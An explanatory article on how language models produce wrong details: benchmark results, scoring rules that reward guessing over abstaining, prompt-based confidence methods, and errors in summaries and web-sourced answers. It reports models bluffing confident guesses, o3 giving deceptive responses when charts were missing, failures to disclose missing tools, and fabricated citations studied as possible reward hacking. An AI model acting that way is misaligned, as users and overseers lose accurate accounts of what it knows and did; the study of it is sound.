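GPT-5.5 had a much better net score than Claude 4.1 Opus even though it gave *more* wrong answers, because its accuracy was 21 percentage points higher. Google's models improved almost entirely by giving fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 soon after the benchmark's launch, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence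 Index*. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the benchmark in April 2026 with a net score of 33, though its accuracy was no higher than the 56% that Gemini 3 Pro had at that point.

By September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. The test changed version during the rise from 44 to 67, but the new version is unlikely to have caused the rise by being easier, since most models score lower on v1.1.

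Some of the progress may still come from how the questions were chosen. Jackson and colleagues tried each question on models from many companies and used the results to make the set hard enough. This tends to select questions that those particular models get wrong. A later model with different gaps in its knowledge would do somewhat better even if it knew no more overall. This probably doesn't explain a rise of more than 60 points, especially as the company has since removed questions that became too easy.

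### Asking live chatbots the same questions every day

Models answer each AA-Omniscience question once, and the questions have precise, settled answers. People also ask chatbots about rules and figures that change. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested leading chatbots on such questions for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Every day for ten weeks, its staff asked the same 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

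Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. But Full Fact found three recurring problems with details:

- Some chatbots gave outdated information as if it were current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure.
- Several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations.
- In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

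In the first two problems, the wrong detail, unlike an invented birthday, is true of some other time or place. For example, "patients pay a charge for each prescription" is true for many people in England but false in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where prescriptions are free. A single-answer benchmark would rarely catch such errors, because its makers remove questions whose answers depend on unstated context.

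Because of the third problem, one correct answer doesn't show that a chatbot is reliable, since it may get the same question wrong on another day. Ten weeks of daily questions give up to 70 answers per question from each chatbot, which is enough to reveal this variation. But there were only 22 questions, all chosen for their importance to the British public, so the results are better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how common they are.

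### A biography checked by its subject

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, avoided the problem of faulty reference answers by testing models on his own life. In *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), he gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in each reply himself. He chose himself partly because he isn't widely known, which makes him more like the average person than a celebrity is. His summary mentions 29 models, but his results list 33.

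Thirteen of the 33 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no errors. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro four, Grok 4 nine, and OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b at least ten. Many of the errors were close to the truth. Monperrus completed his doctorate at the University of Rennes 1 in 2008, but some models gave the year as 2007 or 2009, and others named Lille or Bordeaux as the university. Five models invented names for his research group, with acronyms such as SOFT and SWIT.

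Counting errors favours shorter replies. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest reply and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, about eight times as long, and made the most. A fairer comparison would divide the errors by the number of details in each reply. Another model, Qwen3-235B, replied that there was no widely recognised person of that name. Monperrus considers this true but treats the lack of biographical information as a different kind of failure.

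Monperrus suggests that smaller models may invent specific details more often, but four of the models with no errors were small: GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini. The test used one prompt, one person and one reply per model, so it can't show whether he is right. He also ran it between April 2025 and February 2026, so it doesn't cover the current leading models.

He then tested whether language models could do the checking. The best one, Gemini 3 Pro, found 87.5% of the errors, and nearly 99% of the statements it flagged were real errors. But the model was working from his list of false statements, so the result doesn't show that it can discover errors that aren't already known.

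### From test questions to ordinary answers

These figures don't measure how often people get wrong details in everyday use. Fable's 12% applies to questions designed so that only an expert in the field should be able to answer them. Most people's questions are easier, and many chatbots can now search the web, which changes how often errors occur and what causes them. AA-Omniscience is entirely in English, and many of its sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries. Models may therefore do worse on questions about, say, Finnish tax law than its results suggest.

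However, the length of ordinary answers makes them more likely to contain an error. A benchmark response contains one detail, but a biography or a market report may contain dozens. If each detail has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 20 details has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Errors probably cluster in answers about obscure subjects, so the share of answers with an error would be lower than 33%, but those answers would contain more errors each.

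## Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Models often answer a question even when their internal states carry some sign that they lack the fact. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to the tests that developers use to compare models, most of which give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. On such a test, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. If developers choose models, training data and methods by their scores, they will tend to favour models that guess. The claim about expected scores is simple mathematics, but the claim about developers is much harder to check because it concerns how companies work.

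### Why a guess beats a blank

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and 0 from abstaining. For an unknown birthday, p is only 1/365, but OpenAI points out that over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will still score higher than one that abstains.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under accuracy scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Every question has at least one answer that would earn the point, and the number of plausible answers is finite. At least one of them must therefore have some chance of being right, so giving it has a higher expected score than the 0 for abstaining. Web search doesn't change this, because a wrong guess still scores no lower than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

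Two OpenAI models from 2025 show the effect on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. Kalai and colleagues gave each model the questions alone, then again with a note saying that only correct answers earn credit, so it should guess if unsure.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
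| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5 mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When both models guess, GPT-5 mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the bare questions came from abstaining, not from weaker recall of facts. It also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. The note led it to answer about 62 more questions in every 100, but it got only about six more right, which suggests that roughly 9% of the extra answers were correct.

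### How common this scoring is

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards (public rankings of models) and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. SWE-bench counts both a wrong fix and an admission of uncertainty as failures.

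The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, abstaining may score lower than guessing, because the instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Model graders can also reward bluffing by mistake, since they sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

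One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, separately reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always stated a confidence of 0% would have no calibration error if it got every question wrong, and the largest possible error if it got every question right.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed only ten benchmarks, which they chose for their influence. Most test reasoning, mathematics or programming, not memory for details. The survey dates from mid-2025. Artificial Analysis has since added AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, to its general ranking of models, so evaluations no longer reward guessing quite so uniformly.

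### How large a penalty should be

Deducting points for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, the expected score from guessing is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above 0 only if p is greater than a threshold t, where

t = L / (1 + L)

Take a model with a 60% chance of being right. With L = 1, the threshold is 50%, and guessing has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. With L = 3, the threshold is 75%, and the expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With L = 9, it should answer only if its chance of being right is above 90%. (A 2025 preprint from OpenAI gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

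A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. At a threshold of t = 75%, abstaining earns 0.75 points, while a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, so abstaining is again the better choice.

India's engineering and medical entrance exams penalise wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. Students know the marking scheme before they start, but most AI benchmarks that penalise errors don't state the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, questions that include the scoring rules for wrong answers and abstentions. They want developers of established benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

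Stating the penalty matters because no single confidence threshold suits every penalty. A model that answers whenever it is at least 50% sure will do well when the penalty L is 1 and badly when it is 9. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can do well at both by adjusting its threshold.

### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether changing the scoring would make a method for reducing hallucination look worth adopting. In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. The method was a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't.

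The table shows what happened with the bare questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and slightly more than two-thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

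The researchers repeated the test with open rubrics that offered 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 points for abstaining, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The next table gives average scores at a penalty of 1.

| Model | Question only | Question only, with check | Open rubric | Open rubric, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
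| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Even without the check, all four models scored higher when told about the penalty, and Grok 4 improved the most. With an open rubric, the check also improved every model's score at every penalty, including 0.

That last result is weaker support for open rubrics than it may seem. At a penalty of 1, the check already improved all four scores when the prompt didn't mention scoring, so the penalty alone made the check worthwhile. At a penalty of 0, the rubric included an instruction never to abstain, so each model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. This raised accuracy by 1 or 2 percentage points. The clearer benefit of an open rubric is that models can adapt to it, and they did abstain more as the reward for abstaining rose.

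The models didn't adapt enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 75%, more than 75% of its answers would have been right on average. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. Faulty reference answers might account for a little of it at the highest penalty, where marking a right answer wrong lowers the score for that question by 10 points.

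A negative score can't show whether a model overestimated its chance of being right or estimated it well and answered anyway. A better prompt could help more with the second problem than the first.

### Prompting models to weigh their confidence

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used only a prompt to try to improve a model's choice between answering and abstaining. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it the points for each outcome, and gave it five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 0.7.

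Counting errors alone would favour a model that refused every question, so the researchers asked for a best guess after each abstention to see how many right answers the model had withheld. The table gives their results on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about obscure subjects. The middle row for each model shows results for a simpler prompt that told it to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

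| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53% | 1% |
| | "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| | "I don't know" | 70% | 33% | 16% |
| | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96% | 68% | 0% |
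| | "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12% | 99% |
| | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 20% |

I-CALM reduced errors in all three models without the extreme caution that the simpler prompt produced in Llama. It didn't increase the models' knowledge, and the overall error rate changed only modestly when Zong and colleagues also counted the forced guesses.

They also compared I-CALM with a simple cut-off that keeps the answers with the highest stated confidence. They report that, for the same number of answers, I-CALM was on average 28.7% better at abstaining on wrong answers while keeping right ones. The results varied widely by model, from 78% better for Llama to 16% better for Gemini and 8% worse for GPT-5 mini. For a stronger model, asking for a confidence figure and applying a cut-off afterwards may therefore work just as well.

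None of the three models made good use of the announced points. GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34 points per question, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21, while abstaining every time would have earned 0.40. Kalai and colleagues found the same failure with much larger models and higher penalties.

Tests with more extreme penalties and rewards suggest that GPT-5 mini wasn't working out a threshold at all. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have made the model answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced that share to about 29%. The model should then have stopped answering altogether, because no answer could earn more than 1 point, but it still gave about two-thirds as many right answers as before.

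### Whether test scores shape training

Companies publicise their results on these benchmarks. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on the same three. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise such scores throughout development. That is plausible, and three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, but they offer no records of developers' decisions.

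Some of those decisions did not favour guessing. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini although its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly below o4-mini's, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon abstains on most of the AA-Omniscience questions that it can't answer correctly. Accuracy scores may encourage developers to build models that guess, but they don't stop a company from reducing errors if it wants to.

Training can also reward guessing directly. In reinforcement learning, a developer can reward a model for each correct final answer and give nothing for any other response. The proof that guessing beats abstaining applies here without any assumption about leaderboards. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, treats the idea that rewards favour answering as a hypothesis with some support from theory and training studies. It calls for experiments that assign different rewards at random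 and measure hallucination, useful answers and unnecessary abstention on the same questions. Without such experiments, researchers can't easily separate the effect of the reward from everything else that changes in post-training. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found that fabricated citations rose sharply after post-training, but the study's design couldn't show that rewards were the cause.

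Developers also train models on ratings of whole answers, often through a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models trained this way learn to sound confident and fluent because answers that sound that way tend to get high rewards, and that using language models as judges makes this worse. Zong and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can make models express too much confidence. The same kind of training has reduced some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise a familiar myth more easily than a wrong birth year, so training on their ratings may correct the myth but not the birth year.

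Raters' preferences may also differ from users' interests. A user who asked for a date and received a wrong one might rate the answer highly, then change their mind after checking it. Ratings that favor confident wording are therefore poor evidence that people would rather have a wrong detail than none.

### What too much abstention costs

A model that abstains too readily withholds details that people could have used. In the experiment with four models, GPT-5 gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions when the consistency check was applied. The check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones, so the harm would have to be a little over half as large as the benefit.

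The right balance between guessing and saying "I don't know" depends on what the person needs the answer for. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less damage than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Zong and colleagues describe an injured person who needs to know the deadline for a legal claim. A friend who recently filed a claim in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the person can't afford a lawyer. A friend who has only watched legal dramas should say "I don't know".

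People rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of open rubrics, which test whether a model can follow a stated threshold but not whether it can choose a sensible one. A model could score well at every penalty and still guess about the weight limit when nobody has mentioned the stakes.

A test that grades every response as right, wrong or an abstention gives no proper credit for a less precise answer, a specific hedge or a request for clarification, even if it penalises errors.

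### Errors that the model does not treat as guesses

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object that the argument assumes a model can tell what it doesn't know. In their view, a model built to continue text can't detect that a fact is missing, so no reward can teach it when to abstain. They propose an outside system that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that this prevented all false answers in their tests.

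Their objection is too strong as stated. "I don't know" is also a text continuation, and models can learn when to produce it. Internal signals of familiarity affect whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 abstain. GPT-5 mini could hardly have abstained so selectively on SimpleQA without some internal signal of which questions it could answer correctly. The success of an outside checker shows that stored facts help in checking claims, but not that incentives are useless. Such a checker can also confirm only the facts that somebody has put in the store.

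Penalising wrong answers raises the confidence a model needs before it should answer, but doesn't make the model's estimate of its own chances more accurate. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none. If a model gives its guess at a birthday a 1-in-365 chance of being right, it should abstain at any penalty above about 0.003 points. But if it gives a wrong paper title a 95% chance of being right because it recognises the researcher's name, it should answer at any penalty below 19 points. Even a model that followed the rubric perfectly would then give the wrong title at a penalty of 9 points.

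The consistency check helps estimate how common such errors are. With the bare questions, about a third of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 remained after the check, as did about two-thirds of Claude's. In these cases the model usually gave the same wrong answer twice, which is unlikely if it is choosing at random among many possibilities. Claude had abstained on about a third of the questions before the check, which may have removed many of the errors that vary between attempts. These shares are only a rough estimate, because agreement between two answers doesn't prove that a model would assign them a high probability, and the model may sometimes have misjudged whether they agreed.

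Incentives may still affect these errors indirectly. Under accuracy scoring, a model gains nothing by distinguishing a title it has recalled from one it has made up, because it should answer in both cases. If training penalised wrong answers, a model that could tell them apart would score higher than one that couldn't. Such training could therefore improve a model's judgment as well as its willingness to abstain, which a penalty announced only in the prompt can't do.

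## How wrong details enter summaries and sourced answers

A model that has the relevant text doesn't need to recall the facts in it, but it can still get them wrong. In April 2026, the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack, and Claude falsely replied that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. In a November post, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) explains that the two had run poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol, then analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. The study was qualitative and was not about memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. Claude also dated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018.

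Illingworth doesn't say whether Claude had the paper's text or only its title, and the error would have a different explanation in each case. The title begins "Rhyme and reason", and rhyme is a familiar aid to memory, so a model with only the title could have made up a finding to fit it. A model with the full text would have added a result on a subject the paper never discusses.

### Five routes to a wrong detail

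The table gives an example of each route. The one about Krippendorff's alpha comes from a real summary, and the others are hypothetical.

| Route | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model never had the text | A sales chart that failed to upload, showing 410 units for May | "Sales reached 520 units in May" |
| Parametric knowledge overrides the text | Raters' agreement measured with Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement measured with "Cohen's kappa" |
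| Two passages merge | "Sales rose 8% in Finland. In Sweden they rose 3%." | "Sales rose 8% in Sweden" |
| A number or qualifier shifts | "Coffee drinkers had a 10% lower risk" | "Coffee cuts the risk by 10%" |
| The model elaborates an early error | "The paper appeared in 2018" | "The paper appeared in 2019, the year before the pandemic" |

Older models often failed to report that a text was missing, though this should be the easiest of these problems to report. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which researchers removed all the charts from a set of questions about them. The o3 model gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the thinking version of GPT-5. When the researchers disabled the models' browsing tools or made them return errors, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar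 test with a missing search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

The Krippendorff example comes from Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), who gave five models the full text of their own paper, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, and asked for an abstract. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Cohen's kappa instead of Krippendorff's alpha, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the name of a fact-checking tool from FaStFact to FactCheck. Cohen's kappa is probably more common in training text than Krippendorff's alpha, and "fact check" is certainly more common than "FaStFact". Both errors are therefore consistent with knowledge from training overriding the source, though the abstracts alone can't confirm this.

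The error in another of the five abstracts looks more like a merger of separate details from the paper. The paper reports that human summaries beat the models' by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13 across four fact-checking methods, including one called SAFE. Qwen3.5's abstract gave a range of 0.08 to 0.13 for SAFE alone. The paper mentions SAFE and the 0.13 figure, but it doesn't give 0.13 as the top of a range for SAFE alone.

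Merging should be more of a risk when a model combines several documents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three "deep research" systems, in which several models search the web, take notes and write a long report with citations. Steps that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences checked, compared with 62% for a step that summarised all the documents from a search at once. Merging can't account for the whole difference, because the mistakes include unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations, and the systems used different models.

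Changes to numbers in a summary can be hard to judge, because good summaries also round and add numbers. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose rules for deciding which changes are acceptable. A number passes if it equals a number in the source, is within 5% of one, follows from the source by arithmetic, or expresses the same date differently. "Approximately 2.5 million" passes for 2,487,000, as does a half-year total of $2.5 billion for two quarters of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion. A price of $4.2 billion fails if the source gives $2.8 billion. But the years 2018 and 2019 differ by only 0.05%, so software that treated them as ordinary numbers would accept the wrong date for Illingworth's paper.

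A summary can also drop a qualifier while keeping every number. Illingworth no longer receives invented references and now mostly sees overclaims, such as a correlation reported as a cause. Illingworth cites a 2025 study in which Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts, for example by turning a result about patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. In one part of the study, models' summaries of 100 medical articles were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain broad generalisations. Newer models tended to do worse, but the Claude models stayed close to the originals.

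Finally, one wrong detail can lead to others because a model generates text by continuing what it has already written. Once it has written "2019", text that agrees with 2019 becomes more probable than text that agrees with 2018. In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues found that models often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false statements that they could recognise as false when asked separately. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own mistakes in this way. The models made these later errors because they were continuing from a wrong answer, not because they lacked the relevant knowledge.

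### Contradicting the source and adding to it

Researchers call a detail that contradicts the source, such as "Cohen's kappa", an *intrinsic* hallucination. A detail that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as the 27% memory gain, is an *extrinsic* hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations take more work to check. A reader can catch a contradiction by finding the relevant passage, but has to search the whole document to be sure that it contains nothing about memory.

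Joshua Maynez and colleagues applied this distinction to summaries in 2020, when they had people check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles written by the systems of the time. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were additions, and over 90% of the additions were false. The training data was partly responsible, because its example summaries were the articles' opening sentences, which often contained facts that the rest of the article didn't repeat. The systems therefore learned to add information that wasn't in the text they were summarizing.

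Current models do much better, but all five abstracts that Liu and colleagues collected contained at least one error. They found eight in total, even though the prompt included instructions to preserve quantities and add no new claims. Six errors replaced or reversed something in the paper. For example, Claude gave the number of linguistic measures as eight instead of seven. The other two, including Qwen's range for SAFE, added something that wasn't in the paper.

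This test used one paper, and the researchers who marked it argue in that paper that models still summarise worse than people. One of the eight errors they marked is also debatable. The paper tests what happens when models help to grade their own summaries. Gemini wrote that this mainly raises the models' scores for informativeness and faithfulness, which the researchers marked as a reversal of their finding about coherence and conciseness. But their own table shows that Gemini was right about faithfulness, though wrong about informativeness. The gap between human and model scores changed by an average of 0.14 points for faithfulness and by 0.06 to 0.08 for the other three qualities.

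The main part of the study compared the same five models with human writers on novels, scientific papers, news, recorded talks and European Union laws. Crowd workers, who didn't know which summaries were human, ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries as more faithful, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. On scientific papers, the human summaries led in faithfulness by 0.26 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third of papers and by 0.57 points for the longest third.

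Liu and colleagues also used four automated methods to check individual claims, with scores that are roughly the share of claims with support. When the methods checked claims against only the source, the models averaged 73–79% and people 80–85% on four of the five kinds of text. On the fifth, summaries of scientific papers for general readers, the models averaged 74% and people 69%. When the methods also searched the web, people scored higher on these summaries too, because much of what they had added was true background. The human scores suggest that the methods are strict, so the differences between the models and people are more informative than the scores themselves.

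Liu and colleagues write that models' summaries often contain altered quantities, reversed cause and effect, and reordered events, but they don't count these errors. A reordering might turn "she resigned before the inquiry began" into "she resigned after the inquiry began", which changes the meaning without changing any names or numbers.

Unsupported additions were the main problem in *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), a study of clinical-trial summaries. Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarise 200 completed trials, mostly of cancer treatments, in separate versions for doctors, patients and insurers, for a total of 1,800 summaries. The prompts told the models to use only the trial record. One person scored a small sample from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average score was 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, 2.29 for the accuracy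 of numerical results and 2.73 for statistical claims such as significance.

These scores come from only 51 cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such claims are across the 1,800. Williams scored the full set with a small model that estimates whether the trial record implies each sentence, but its scores had almost no correlation with the human scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). Williams explains that a plausible claim may score well because it doesn't contradict the record. In principle, though, such a model should distinguish a claim the record supports from one it merely doesn't contradict, so a better checker might catch more unsupported claims.

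Williams also cites a larger study from 2025 with a much lower rate, in which Elham Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in summaries of medical text. The clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and classed 44% of those as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. At the 1.47% rate, a ten-sentence summary would have about a 14% chance of containing a hallucination if the errors were independent. Williams's scores imply far more problems, perhaps because the scorer applied a stricter standard or the summaries had to suit three different audiences.

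### Why long answers are rarely free of errors

If each claim in an answer has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* claims are right is 0.98ⁿ. An answer with 50 claims has about a 36% chance of being entirely right and contains one error on average.

Suppose instead that 80% of answers concern familiar subjects, where each claim is right 99.5% of the time, and 20% concern obscure ones, where each claim is right 92% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 98%, but errors cluster in the answers on obscure subjects, so the share of 50-claim answers with no errors rises from 36% to about 63%. The answers that do contain errors average 2.7 each instead of 1.6, so finding one error is a good reason to expect more. Elaboration also makes errors cluster, because one wrong date can lead to several wrong statements in the same answer.

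To measure accuracy per claim, researchers first have to divide an answer into claims. Sewon Min and colleagues introduced a widely used method, FActScore, in 2023. It breaks a text into short statements, each with a single piece of information, and calculates

FActScore = supported statements / all statements

The sentence "Kalai completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2002" contains three claims: the doctorate, the university and the year. Only the year is wrong, so the sentence scores 2/3 if each claim is scored separately and 0 if the sentence is scored as a whole. Error rates are therefore hard to compare between studies that divide text differently.

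SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, also rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone, turning "He finished it in 2001" into "Adam Kalai finished his doctorate in 2001". It then drops statements that don't bear on the question and checks the rest with up to five rounds of Google searches. Wei and colleagues also created LongFact, a set of questions that ask for detailed answers about a particular person, place or other object, or about a broad concept.

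The share of supported claims has a weakness as a measure, because a model can raise it by writing less. Wei and colleagues therefore combine it with a second score that rewards an answer for reaching a desired number of supported claims, *K*. If S is the number of supported claims and P is their share of all claims, then

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If *K* = 50, an answer with ten claims, all supported, has a P of 100% but an R of 20%, so its final score is 33%. An answer with 48 supported claims out of 50 scores 96%, even though it contains two errors and the shorter answer contains none. Someone who needs a full account would prefer the longer answer, but someone who will copy a single figure from it might not.

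### What web search fixes and what it leaves

OpenAI used LongFact questions and FActScore's biography requests to compare GPT-5 with and without web browsing. Its o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, then checked them online in batches of ten, marking each as true, false or unsure. The table shows the share of claims with errors that OpenAI reported in August 2025 for GPT-5's thinking version and for o3.

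| Questions | GPT-5, no browsing | GPT-5, browsing | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, which are full of dates, places and job titles. OpenAI found errors in nearly a quarter of the biographical claims o3 made without browsing, and browsing cut the error rate by about three-quarters for both o3 and GPT-5. On questions about concepts, it cut GPT-5's rate by about a third and o3's by about a quarter. These results fit the idea that search mainly supplies arbitrary facts that a model hasn't stored or can't recall.

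These rates may be slightly too low, because a model and a checker that both browse can find the same mistaken page, and the checker will then mark a false claim as true.

The rates were higher on prompts like those people send to ChatGPT. With browsing on, OpenAI found minor or major errors in 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's thinking version, compared with 12.7% for o3, and at least one major error in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses. The average response contained about 7.5 claims, 7.2 of them correct. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one, usually a minor one. Another language model graded the claims and agreed with human checkers 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the humans did.

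Newer figures are harder to compare. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2's thinking version did about as well as its predecessors, or slightly better, on such prompts. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI instead used conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. Because OpenAI chose these conversations for their errors, the rates don't show how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use. The test also doesn't compare results with and without browsing.

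Search can supply facts that a model lacks and replace outdated ones. It doesn't help if the model relies on an unreliable page, confuses two people with the same name, or changes a number while summarising what it found. A page with a wrong date can also make an answer worse, since the model may repeat that date when it would have given the right one from memory.

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published a large study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and rated more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. About 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented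 and outdated details. One answer, given after Pope Francis had died, named him as the current pope.

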